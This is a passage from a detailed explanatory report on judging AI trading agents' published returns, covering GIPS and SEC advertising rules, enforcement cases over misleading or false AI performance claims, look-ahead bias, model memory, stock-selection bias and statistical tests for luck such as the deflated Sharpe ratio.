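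GIPS also allows a record to move from one firm to another only if substantially all the decision-makers move, the decision-making process stays intact and independent, the new firm holds the supporting records, and there is no break between the two records. This seems a reasonable test for an operator that moves its agent to a new company. The model, prompt, tools and trading rules would all have to move together.

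### Where the translation fails

A company that sells trading software but manages no money cannot claim GIPS compliance. It has no discretionary accounts to put into a composite, and GIPS excludes advisory-only assets from a firm's total assets. GIPS also prohibits the company from saying that its method is "consistent" with the standards. The same applies to people who run agents on their own savings and to organisers of trading contests.

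The test for moving a track record to a new firm does not work for AI agents because software is easy to copy. A human team that changes firms stops working at the old one, but the same model and prompt can run at twenty companies at once, and each could claim that its decision-maker earned the original record. An auditor should credit the record only to the operator that held the accounts and treat the copies as new agents.

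Composites are designed for firms that choose the strategy, but in the DX Terminal Pro contest the account owners wrote their own. If each owner's text counts as a strategy, the contest had thousands of composites of one account each. The composite rules would then allow the operator to publish only the best few, but those results would be useless to a reader. If all the accounts form one composite, its return averages strategies that nobody would deliberately combine. The single composite is still better for judging the platform, provided the operator also shows the spread of results.

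Another problem is that model providers replace their models every few months, so a five-year record of an agent might cover a dozen of them. Such a record could show that the operator chooses and supervises models well, but it would give a customer little reason to expect the same return from the latest model.

### The SEC Marketing Rule

GIPS is voluntary, but the Marketing Rule is mandatory for advisers registered with the SEC. When the two conflict, a GIPS firm must follow the law and disclose the difference, as Robinson explains.

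An adviser that advertises a real record must show net returns at least as prominently as gross ones. Unless the portfolio is a private fund, the adviser must also show returns over one, five and ten years, or over the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. If it shows one portfolio as an example of a strategy, it generally has to include the others with substantially similar aims. It can leave some out only if doing so does not make the result materially higher. This is looser than the GIPS composite rules but has a similar purpose.

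Hypothetical performance means results that none of the adviser's actual portfolios achieved. Backtests, model portfolios and projected returns all count, so an adviser that advertised a result like JPMorgan's test of eight agents would be advertising hypothetical performance. So would one that advertised paper trading. The adviser must meet three conditions:

1. It has policies reasonably designed to ensure that the results are relevant to the likely financial situation and investment objectives of the intended audience.
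2. It gives enough information for that audience to understand the criteria and assumptions.
3. It gives enough information for that audience to understand the risks and limitations.

The first condition is the hardest to meet for a company that sells to the public. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2020, it said that advisers generally would not be able to use hypothetical performance in advertisements aimed at a mass audience. A backtest on the home page of a registered adviser's trading app is therefore difficult to defend, even with many caveats. The rule makes an exception for some interactive tools that let users simulate the likelihood of different outcomes. A button that replays a user's prompt on last year's prices probably does not qualify, because it shows one past result without any likelihoods.

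### Titan's 2,700%

The SEC brought its first case under the Marketing Rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management, an adviser that sold its strategies through an app. Titan had advertised "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a crypto strategy. The SEC found the advertisements misleading because they left out material information, including that the figure assumed the strategy's returns from its first three weeks would continue for a whole year.

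A 2,700% return turns $1 into $28. Over a year of about 17.4 three-week periods, that takes a gain of roughly 21% in each one. If the strategy had lost 10% in its fourth week, annualizing the four-week result would have given about 200%. The three-week gain may well have been real, but Titan turned it into hypothetical performance by projecting it over 49 weeks that had not happened.

Titan agreed to pay an $850,000 penalty and more than $192,000 in disgorgement and interest, without admitting or denying the findings. The case also covered other conduct, including conflicting disclosures about who held clients' crypto assets. In September 2023 the SEC charged nine more advisers with advertising hypothetical performance on their websites without the required policies. The SEC did not have to show that the numbers were wrong in those cases.

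### False claims about AI

An advertisement can also misstate what produced the return. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two advisers over their claims about AI. Delphia had said that AI models using its clients' data guided its investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000.

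A third case that year was closer to trading agents. In October 2024 the SEC charged companies in the Rimar Capital group and two people behind them for raising nearly $4 million from 45 investors with false statements about a trading platform that supposedly used AI.

Because of these cases, evidence of what made each trade matters legally as well as technically. Jia and colleagues' paper-trading account, for example, ran on fallback rules. If an adviser advertised its gain as the work of a language model, the figure would be correct but the claim about its source would be false.

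### Guidance and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Recent SEC guidance has mostly given advisers more freedom in how they show fees. In March 2025, SEC staff said they would not object to certain gross-only figures, such as the Sharpe ratio, if the advertisement also showed the whole portfolio's gross and net returns with at least equal prominence. GIPS recommends calculating risk measures from gross-of-fees returns and requires firms to disclose whether they used gross or net returns. The choice matters for products with high fees. For example, an agent that earns 10 points a year above the risk-free rate with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 before fees and 0.7 after fees of three points.

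In January 2026 SEC staff addressed advisers whose future customers will pay higher fees than past ones did. A footnote in the SEC's original explanation of the rule had led some advisers to think that they must always deduct the higher fee. According to Robinson's summary, the staff think this depends on the circumstances and that advisers may illustrate the difference in other ways. A start-up that ran its agent free for early users may therefore be able to show their actual returns, but it would be wise to show the effect of the new subscription fee beside them.

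In June 2025 the SEC also withdrew a rule it had proposed in 2023 on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The rule could have covered many AI tools. The SEC has continued to bring fraud cases. In December 2025 it sued three supposed crypto trading platforms and four investment clubs, alleging that the clubs attracted people with AI-generated investment tips, that no trading took place on the platforms, and that the scheme took at least $14 million.

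The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has separate rules for brokers, which generally forbid them to project performance. A proposal open for comment until 18 March 2026 would let them show projected and targeted returns if they have a reasonable basis for the assumptions and disclose the limitations. Robinson notes that the proposal does not address backtests.

### Which sellers fall outside the rules

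The Marketing Rule applies to advisers that have registered with the SEC or are required to. An adviser, broadly, is someone paid to advise others about securities. Many publishers of agent returns do not fit that description:

| Who publishes the return | Main US rules on the claim |
|---|---|
| An SEC-registered adviser that trades for clients | The Marketing Rule |
| A broker that offers agents to its customers | FINRA's rules on communications with the public |
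| An adviser on futures, including crypto perpetuals where US law treats them as futures | Rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which require a warning beside simulated results |
| A seller of software that gives no individual advice | The general ban on deceptive advertising, and fraud law |
| A researcher, a contest organiser or a user posting a screenshot | Fraud law, if someone deceives investors |

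Smaller advisers usually register with a state instead of the SEC, and state rules vary. It is also uncertain when selling software counts as giving investment advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that the publisher of a general investment newsletter was not an adviser under the federal law. A company that sells the same trading program to everyone can make a similar argument. The argument is weaker if the program reads a customer's finances, chooses trades to suit them and places the orders, as many agents do.

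An agent that trades only Bitcoin may be outside the securities rules, because US regulators generally do not treat Bitcoin itself as a security. Its seller can still face a fraud case. In January 2024 the CFTC warned the public about sellers who promise large returns from AI trading bots.

A published return can be lawful even if its calculation meets no standard. A software seller with no clients has the most freedom to choose the record it publishes, and it cannot claim GIPS compliance.

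## Checking a backtest for information the agent could not have had

A backtest has look-ahead bias when the agent trades on information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade. This can happen even if the company logs every order, charges realistic costs and reports every run. The bias has three main sources. The input data may contain a headline or price that did not exist when the agent made its decision. The model may have learned about the test period from its training text. The people who picked the stocks and dates may have known how those stocks performed.

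An auditor has to check the timing of inputs, the model's memory of later events and the choice of assets separately, because a safeguard against one kind of leak does little about the others. Xu and colleagues point out that feeding a model only dated historical documents does not show that the model lacked knowledge of later events. In their review, all 14 studies to which the timing criterion applied documented the timing of their inputs only in part. Eleven of 16 reported nothing about what the model might remember. None of 14 rebuilt the historical list of available assets or explained how it treated assets that stopped trading.

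### News matched to the wrong price

Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date. Suppose a company's shares close at $100 at 16:00 on Tuesday, and at 16:05 the company reports better profits than analysts expected. The shares open at $104 on Wednesday and close at $103.80. A backtest that dates the headline to Tuesday lets the agent buy at $100 and records a gain of 3.8%. A trader who acted on the headline at Wednesday's open would have lost 0.2% by the close.

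Wang built rta-bench-1, released in November 2026, partly to measure this error. The benchmark replays three periods of the US stock market: the rally from January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth close, the agent receives a prompt with the state of the market, its portfolio, and data on 56 large US stocks, including up to three recent headlines for each. Its orders fill at the next day's open. The agent starts with $100,000, may hold at most ten stocks, and cannot sell short. The main study covers 91 runs of six models from four companies.

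A headline enters a prompt only if its publication time falls strictly before that day's close. When a time stamp is unclear, the program errs towards showing the news late. It treats an item with a date but no time as published at the end of that day, and it reads a time with no time zone as New York time. If that time was actually in UTC, the program treats the headline as published four or five hours later than it was.

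To show what the timing is worth, Wang tested a simple rule that uses no language model. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short after a miss or a cut. Wang applied it to the 2026 data in two ways:

| How the backtest handles news and trades | Trades | Average per trade | Headlines from after the close |
|---|---|---|---|
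| Matches by calendar date, trades from close to close | 444 | +32.0 basis points | +103.0 |
| Replays by publication time, trades from the next open | 458 | −6.7 basis points | −8.3 |

The 178 headlines published after the close account for the difference. If each of them produced one trade, the other 266 trades in the first row lost about 15 basis points on average, so the rule's whole profit came from news that nobody could have read in time.

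Other kinds of news show the same pattern. Wang had a GPT model sort headlines into 11 types of event and mark each as good or bad for the stock, which gives 22 combinations. Five of the 22 were statistically significant predictors of the next day's return when Wang used calendar dates, but none were when Wang used publication times. After bad earnings news, for example, the stock fell a further 0.79% from that day's close, but only 0.08% from the next open. Companies tend to report earnings outside trading hours. Among headlines with new facts, 39% of those on earnings came out after the close, compared with 1% of those on analysts' ratings, so a backtest of an earnings strategy is much more exposed to this error than one of a ratings strategy.

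A faster agent might catch part of the move by trading before the next open. Wang checked this with hourly prices for the ten stocks with the most earnings and guidance news in 2026. Within about an hour of such a headline, the stock had moved 0.40% in the direction of the news, relative to the market. A trade made then and held to the next day's close earned an average of 0.41% after costs, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

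### When a leak does not raise the return

The calendar-date error that made the simple rule look profitable did not help the agents. Wang reran two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on all three periods with evening headlines included in the prompt a day early, and compared each run with an otherwise identical one. Across 18 pairs, the leaked news changed the total return by −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +1.9. The agents' worst five-day loss was larger with the leaked news in 17 of the 18 pairs.

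The returns were modest partly because orders still filled at the next open, when the price already reflected the evening's news. The agents also apparently made little use of news, since they earned about as much in another test with no headlines. A modest return is therefore not good evidence that a backtest is free of leaks. The same error could greatly inflate the returns of an agent that trades at the close and holds for a day.

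### Replaying a run with a random future

Reading a backtest's code may not reveal a leak, so rta-bench-1 also tests each finished run for one:

1. The program saves every reply the model gave during the run.
2. It chooses a cut day, copies the market data, and replaces every price and headline after the cut with random ones.
3. It runs the backtest again on the altered copy, using the saved replies instead of calling the model.
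4. It compares every prompt up to the cut with the original, byte for byte.

The saved replies keep the agent's trades the same up to the cut, so any difference in a prompt must come from data that did not yet exist. The check uses three cuts per run and needs no new model calls.

Whether the check caught a leak depended on where the cuts fell. Suppose the agent decides on Tuesday, and the program wrongly includes Tuesday evening's headlines. If the cut falls at Tuesday's close, random text replaces those headlines, the prompt changes and the run fails the check. If the cut falls on Wednesday, the headlines are unchanged, so the prompt matches and the check misses the leak. If the cut falls on Monday, the check does not cover Tuesday's prompt.

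The software placed its cuts 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, as if the agent decided every day. But the agent decided only every fifth day, so each cut had about a one in five chance of landing on a decision day, and all three would miss about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). One cut landed on a decision day in 2020, two did in 2022, and none did in 2026.

Wang planted four kinds of leak in four recorded runs from each period, 48 leaks in all. Three kinds last only a day: news matched by calendar date, the next day's return in the prompt, and headline times shifted four hours early. The fourth dated one in every 20 headlines three days early. The original check caught every leak in the 2020 and 2022 runs but missed all 12 one-day leaks in the 2026 runs. After Wang moved each cut to the nearest decision day, the check caught all 48 and raised no false alarm on the unaltered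 program. An auditor using a test like this should plant a few known leaks first, because a test that reports no leaks may be unable to detect them.

A backtest can pass this check and still leak information if its time stamps are wrong. If a news vendor stamps a story with the time of the event instead of the time of publication, a story published after the decision can fall before the cut in both copies, so the prompts match and the check misses the leak. Xu and colleagues list other inputs whose dates can mislead, such as financial statements that a company later revised and news that an outlet later corrected. An agent's saved notes also need accurate time stamps, because a summary written after a trade must not reach a decision that the backtest places before it.

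### What the model remembers

The replay check cannot detect a model's memory, because it reuses the model's old replies. To test memory directly, Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna the name of a stock and a 20-day window in 2022, with no market data, and asked how the stock moved. The rank correlation between the guesses and the actual moves was 0.69 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). Like Kendall's tau, this measure is 1 when two orders match. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

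For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.55, so it could be zero. Other models had memorized less of 2022, with correlations of 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. JPMorgan's test of eight agents covered twenty simulated years, most of which must predate the training cutoffs of the models it used.

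Wang found no sign that the memory led to profit. In a second test, GPT-5.6 Luna forecast how stocks would move over the next 20 days from the same data, with and without real names. Wang scored the forecasts by how often the model gave a stock that rose a higher chance of rising than one that fell. Guessing would score 0.5. Real names lowered the model's score by 0.047.

Full trading runs gave a similar result. Wang compared 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompts showed real names and dates. The runs that showed them returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but because the agents held more stock. Their beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, was 0.21 higher.

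This is reassuring for one benchmark, but it does not show that other backtests are free of leaked information. Wang cautions that an agent asked different questions might use what its model remembers. Xu and colleagues add that a model that fails a recall test may still have memorized the information, because the test asks for it in only one way.

### Hiding names and dates

Researchers can try to keep a model from using its memory by masking, which means hiding the clues that trigger that memory. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies masking in KTD-Fin, a benchmark in which agents trade the 300 large Chinese shares of the CSI 300 index. The program keeps a private table that pairs each stock code with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. Prompts contain only the aliases. When the agent requests data on asset_0006, the program looks up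 the real stock, fetches the figures and puts the alias back before returning them. The aliases change from one run to the next.

The returns and price movements stay real, so the agent has the same evidence with and without the mask. KTD-Fin supplies no news or company accounts, so facts the model recalls from memory are easy to spot. With real stock codes, one model justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it the "liquor leader" and citing a price jump on a particular 18 October, neither of which was in its data. With aliases, the same model gave only reasons such as a stock's 20-day return and low volatility.

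Masking the names barely changed the returns. Over ten test windows of about 43 trading days, the model's median return when it could look up data was −2.11% with real names and −1.83% with masks. When it received only stock codes and its account balance, it lost 0.16% trading with real names and held cash with masks. The names therefore affected the model's stated reasons and, in the second setup, whether it traded at all. Zhu and colleagues ran this full comparison on only one model.

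Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models could undo the mask. They gave ten models the masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date and asked them to identify both. The best model included the right stock in its five guesses 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. Five random picks from 300 stocks would include the right one only 1.7% of the time, so the best model did better than chance, although Zhu and colleagues treat the results as close to guessing. An agent in a two-year run also sees the same alias throughout, which gives it more information for identifying the stock than a single date does.

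Masking is hardest when the price movements are well known. The US market's fall of a third in 23 trading days in 2020, for example, is recognisable without a date. News headlines add further clues, so for blind runs Wang's program masks the names of companies and of well-known people and products in them. It also removes dates and rescales share prices, but Wang acknowledges that some clues remain. Telling the model to ignore what it knows works less well than masking. Zhu and colleagues cite a forecasting study, OracleProto, in which such instructions failed.

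### Testing after the cutoff, and models with an early one

A cleaner safeguard is to test a model only on dates after its training cutoff, but this leaves little data to test on. Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff is June 2026, so less than five months of Wang's 2026 period fall after it. The 2022 bear market came before the cutoffs of all six of Wang's models, so none of them can be tested cleanly on a year like that. The window shrinks with each new model, and two models with different cutoffs can be compared fairly only on dates after the later cutoff.

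The developer states the cutoff, and Xu and colleagues note that nobody has independently verified it. They also warn that a lower return after the cutoff does not by itself show that the model had been relying on memory before it, because the market also changed between the two periods.

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before the test period. A model trained on text up to the end of 2005 can trade through 2006 without having memorized what happened, and researchers could build a series of such models to cover several decades. Xu and colleagues point out that this approach requires reliable dates for the training text. A web page from 2004 that somebody edited in 2009 would carry the later information into the model. A model trained on a limited amount of old text is also likely to be weaker than the commercial models people use to trade, so its backtest would be poor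 evidence of how those models perform.

### Stocks chosen with hindsight

A backtest can pass every check above and still benefit from hindsight in its list of stocks. Suppose a researcher tests an agent on 2010 to 2020 using today's S&P 500 members. The list leaves out companies that went bankrupt during that period and includes companies that were small in 2010 and later grew large. An agent that picked from it at random would probably have beaten the index.

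Wang's benchmark shows how large the effect can be, because its 56 stocks are today's large companies. The table compares a basket that holds all of them in equal amounts with an S&P 500 index fund:

| Period | Basket of 56 stocks | Index fund | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +40.1% | +17.2% | +22.9 |
| 2022 | −12.4% | −18.6% | +6.2 |
| 2026 (to 11 November) | +11.4% | +12.1% | −0.7 |

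The basket's advantage over the index fund was largest in the earliest period and had disappeared by 2026, as one would expect if it came from the choice of stocks. Equal weighting may also have contributed, since the index fund puts more money into the largest companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% in its masked run of 2020, eight points more than the index fund but almost 15 points less than the basket, so the choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. When a backtest uses a hand-picked list, the auditor should ask for the return of a basket of the same stocks.

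The better remedy is to rebuild the list as it stood at the time. This requires the index's members on each past date and price histories for companies that later left the stock market, including shareholders' final loss or payout. Less obvious selection rules can also leak future information. Xu and colleagues found that the evaluation of FinCon, a multi-agent system, used only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start of the test how much news coverage each company would get during it.

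### FINSABER

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a testing framework called FINSABER that uses historical lists. At the start of each year from 2004, it takes the companies then in the S&P 500, including those that later disappeared, and selects a few by a fixed rule, such as drawing five at random or taking the five with the strongest recent price rises. Each strategy then trades each selected stock for that year. The random rule drew 91 different companies over the two decades.

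Li and colleagues tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, against simple strategies, including buying a stock and holding it. The figures are averages across stocks and years, with the Sharpe ratio in brackets:

| Stocks selected | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 6.7% a year (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Five with the strongest recent rises | 9.9% a year (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

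FinAgent's 14.0% is the only case in the table where an agent earned more than buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower, which suggests that a few large gains pulled up the average return.

Li and colleagues also tested Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, four well-known companies on which the agents' developers had reported good results. Buying and holding these earned an average of 22.2% a year, compared with 6.7% for the random stocks. The two tests used windows of different lengths, so the gap is approximate, but most of it must come from the choice of companies, which gives any agent tested on those four an advantage of about 15 points a year.

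FINSABER corrects for the choice of stocks, but not for the model's memory. The GPT models behind the agents may have read about much of the test period. Li and colleagues argue that this would only have helped the agents, which still trailed the simple strategies. The argument works because the agents did poorly; if they had won, nobody could have told whether memory was the reason. FINSABER also records the date of each news item but not the time, so evening headlines may have reached the agents early, which would also favour them if it had any effect.

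### Dates chosen with hindsight

Short tests leave room to choose the dates, and Li and colleagues list several, including six months for FinMem and FinAgent and three months for TradingAgents. They reran FinMem on its original dates, from October 2022 to April 2023, with two GPT models and ordinary broker's commissions:

| Stock | FinMem, as its developers reported | Rerun with GPT-4o | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Buy and hold |
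|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +61.8% | +5.3% | +19.9% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | +36.4% | +16.2% | +32.5% | +43.1% |
| Amazon | +4.9% | −20.1% | +2.8% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | +23.3% | +12.8% | −7.1% | +21.2% |

All eight reruns came out below the reported figures, although they covered the same dates. The choice of model, the costs and the randomness of the replies could each have contributed.

Li and colleagues attribute the fall in FinMem's Microsoft return mentioned earlier, from +23.26% to −22.04%, to extending the test by two months. But they took the −22.04% from the paper on FinCon, whose developers had run FinMem as a rival to their own system, so the two figures come from different teams as well as different test periods.

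The second figure cannot come from continuing the first run. To go from +23.26% to −22.04%, the account would have had to lose 37% in the two extra months, but the FinCon paper gives FinMem's largest drawdown on Microsoft as 29%. Microsoft's shares also rose by about 9% in those months. Two runs of a system with the same name can therefore differ by 45 percentage points. Finding out how much of that difference came from the dates would require running one fixed version of FinMem over both periods.

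## Judging whether the result could be luck

Even if a return is accurate, complete, net of every cost and free of leaked information, the agent may have earned it by luck. The agent traded through one stretch of market history, which may have suited it, the language model might have answered differently on another run, and the publisher may have chosen the result because it was the best of many. A longer record reduces uncertainty about the market, and repeated runs reduce uncertainty about the model. Correcting for selection requires a count of everything the publisher tried.

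### How long a record needs to be

A Sharpe ratio computed from a record is only an estimate of the agent's true ratio, the one it would show over an unlimited number of similar years. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived how far off the estimate is likely to be. For an annualized ratio, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is approximately:

Standard error ≈ √((1 + SR² ÷ 2q) ÷ years)

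Here SR is the annual Sharpe ratio and q is the number of returns in a year. With daily returns the SR² term is tiny, so the standard error is about 1 ÷ √years. Dividing the ratio by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

t ≈ annual Sharpe ratio × √years

Analysts usually want a t-statistic of at least 2, which an agent with no skill reaches about 2% of the time. Agents with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 average a t-statistic of 2 after four years, but half of them will still fall below 2, so a reliable test takes about eight years.

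| True annual Sharpe ratio | Record at which t averages 2 | Record for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

Live contests are far shorter than this. A 17-day crypto contest, such as the first season of Alpha Arena, covers less than a twentieth of a year, so the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 4.6. An agent would need a ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. With daily volatility of 4%, its daily returns would have to add up to about 33% over the 17 days.

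The formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve. The returns of an agent that sells options do not, because it collects small gains on most days and occasionally takes a large loss. Slides published by QWAFAFEW (2017), a society for quantitative investors, give a correction by the economist Elmar Mertens, which uses the skewness of the returns (how lopsided they are) and their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur):

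Standard error per period ≈ √((1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²) ÷ number of returns)

In this version SR is the ratio per period, such as per day. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. For an agent with an annual ratio of 3, a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 30, the standard error is about a third larger than the simple formula gives, so the record has to be about 80% longer. The correction works only if the record already contains a large loss, so an agent that has not yet had one will look safe.

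Lo also warned that multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to annualize it is right only if returns in different months are unrelated. In the earlier example of smoothed returns, the reported monthly ratio of 0.35 would annualize to 1.22, but the true returns give 0.87.

The uncertainty in Wang's runs on rta-bench-1 is about what the formula predicts. Each run covers about a year, and the 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, which implies a standard error of about 1. The median standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14 points to reach a t of 2 after one year. A true alpha of 3 points, excellent for a fund manager, would take about 23 years to detect.

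Even a long and profitable record may not rule out luck. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) backtested a well-known strategy of buying assets whose prices have been rising. Over nine years of data not used to design it, the strategy gained 55% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, but its t-statistic was only about 1.5. A portfolio with random weights gained 23% over the same period.

### Counting days instead of trades

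An agent's thousands of trades in a month can be a smaller sample than they seem, because positions opened on the same day tend to rise and fall together. If 300 agents buy Bitcoin on the morning of a crash, their 300 losses provide little more evidence about the agents' skill than one loss would.

Barton and colleagues treat the market day as the unit of analysis. In the DX Research Group's data, confidence intervals that treated every position as independent were about 2.5 times too narrow, as if the group had six times as much data as it did.

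Auditors usually estimate the uncertainty in an average return with a bootstrap that resamples whole days. The auditor draws days at random from the record, allowing repeats, until the sample is as long as the original, then computes the sample's average return. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. If one day's results affect the next, the auditor draws blocks of consecutive days instead.

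Barton and colleagues computed such intervals for agents grouped by trading style (8 groups), prompt template (6) and cohort (9). None of the 23 intervals lay entirely above zero. The closest was for a cohort that averaged 22.6 basis points, with an interval from −0.2 to +47.0. An interval 2.5 times narrower would have run from about 13 to 32, and the cohort would have looked profitable.

Groups of agents can also perform differently because they traded on different dates. The DX group once believed it had found the only profitable style of agent and, separately, the only profitable edition. It retracted both findings after checking which days each style and edition had traded.

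If some agents have skill, the best agents in one period should tend to do well in the next. In the DX fleet, the rank correlation between agents' results in the two periods was 0.018, and a second version of the test gave 0.07. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

### Variation between runs of the same agent

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models produced completely different sequences of trades from identical market data even at a temperature of zero, which should make replies repeatable. The models also tended to buy immediately after selling, or the reverse, and minimum holding periods in the prompt did not fully stop this. The paper proposes having the model write its strategy as code, which trades the same way every time, so that randomness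 affects only which strategy the model writes.

Models differ greatly in how often they make a different choice when given the same case again. The DX group ran several models three times on each of 280 test cases and required them to take a position every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The changes did not measurably worsen results, because the choices did about as well as random ones in every repeat.

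Small differences in trades can add up to large differences in return. Wang's study compared runs of the same model over the same period that differed only in the random seed (the number that starts a random process). On average, two such runs ended 5.2 percentage points apart. Repeating a run with the same seed gave a gap of 5.4 points, although small code changes between the runs may explain part of that gap. The average returns of the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

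If repeated runs follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points between them implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The difference between single runs of two models then has a standard error of 6.5 points, so even a gap of 8.7 points would be only 1.3 standard errors. It would take about 19 runs of each model to distinguish two models whose true returns over a period differ by 3 points.

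The DX group measures this noise with a null arm, a comparison between agents that run identical prompt templates. Their profits differed by about $3,500, so the group treats any smaller difference between templates as noise. A 15-minute difference in schedule can also change the result. Three pairs of otherwise identical agents ended with −$88 and +$21, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75.

### Why reruns do not add market history

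Repeating a backtest a hundred times is cheap, and the average of a hundred runs looks like strong evidence. But every run goes through the same market. For k runs over one year:

Variance of the average return = market variance + model variance ÷ k

Suppose the market contributes a standard deviation of 15 points to an agent's annual return and the model's randomness contributes 4.6. The total standard deviation for one run is 15.7 points. Averaging a hundred runs over the same year reduces it to 15.0, whereas averaging one run's annual returns over two years reduces it to 11.1. Xu and colleagues likewise note that complete reruns measure variation given one market path and do not create independent histories.

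Reruns are still the right way to compare two models on the same days, since both face the same market, but the conclusion applies only to those days. If one model won because it held more cash in a falling market, a hundred reruns would confirm the win, and the model could still lose the next year.

### The best of several trials

A trial is any configuration that someone tested and could have chosen to report. Suppose a researcher runs N trials on one year of data and none has any skill. Each estimated annual Sharpe ratio is then roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

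About one draw in N lies above the point Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), so the largest draw is usually near it (Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution back into a value). The largest draw sometimes lands much further out, which pulls its average up. Extreme-value theory gives the size of this pull, and Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use it to approximate the average:

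Expected best ≈ (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For 12 trials the two points are 1.38 and 1.87, and the weighted average is about 1.7. With more than one year of data, the result is divided by √years.

| Independent trials without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Chance that at least one reaches a t of 2 | Years of data that bring the expected best down to 1 |
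|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 24% | 2.8 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 64% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | Almost 100% | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues call the last column the minimum backtest length. By their rule, a researcher with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent configurations. Holding back data for a final test helps only if the researcher looks at it once. If they see a poor result, revise the prompt and test again, the final test becomes part of the search.

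The number of trials depends on what the publisher could have selected. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings, 12 configurations in all, and runs each five times. If the researcher picks the configuration with the best average, there are 12 trials. If the researcher can report the best single run, there are 60 results to choose from. Prompts that the researcher abandoned or rewrote after seeing a return count too. Xu and colleagues checked 16 evaluations for a correction for the number of trials and found none.

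Trials are rarely independent, because variants of one prompt make many of the same trades. If the results of 12 trials have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the expected best result falls from 1.7 to about 0.7. But all 12 can still look good by luck if the period suited them.

Choosing when to check the results is another form of selection. The DX group recalculated one p-value (the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect) as new data arrived, and it went from 0.0067 to 0.19 to 0.0277. A publisher who stopped at the first or third reading would have reported a significant result. If there is no real effect, testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives at least one false positive about 14% of the time, and testing at ten points raises that to about 19%. The simplest remedy is to fix the end date in advance. A publisher who wants to test five times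 can instead require a p-value below about 0.016 each time.

A good result can also come from trying many definitions and picking the best one. The DX group tested 35 overlapping definitions of a trading signal and found that one gave an interval above zero. It concluded that chance alone would produce about that many. Its rule is to fix the definition before the test or report all the variants.

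### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combined the correction for selection with the correction for unusual returns. The first step is to work out the Sharpe ratio that the best of N trials without skill would be expected to show:

SR₀ = √V × ((1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)))

The second step compares the selected trial with that threshold:

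DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²))

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SR | Sharpe ratio of the selected trial per period, such as per day, before annualizing | The trial's returns |
| T | Number of returns | The trial's returns |
| γ₃ and γ₄ | Skewness and kurtosis | The trial's returns |
| N | Number of independent trials | The log of everything the researcher tried |
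| V | Variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, in the same time unit as SR | The results of all trials, including rejected ones |

Suppose the best trial has an annual ratio of 2.0 on 252 daily returns that follow a bell curve, and the trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 1, which is what luck alone would produce in a year.

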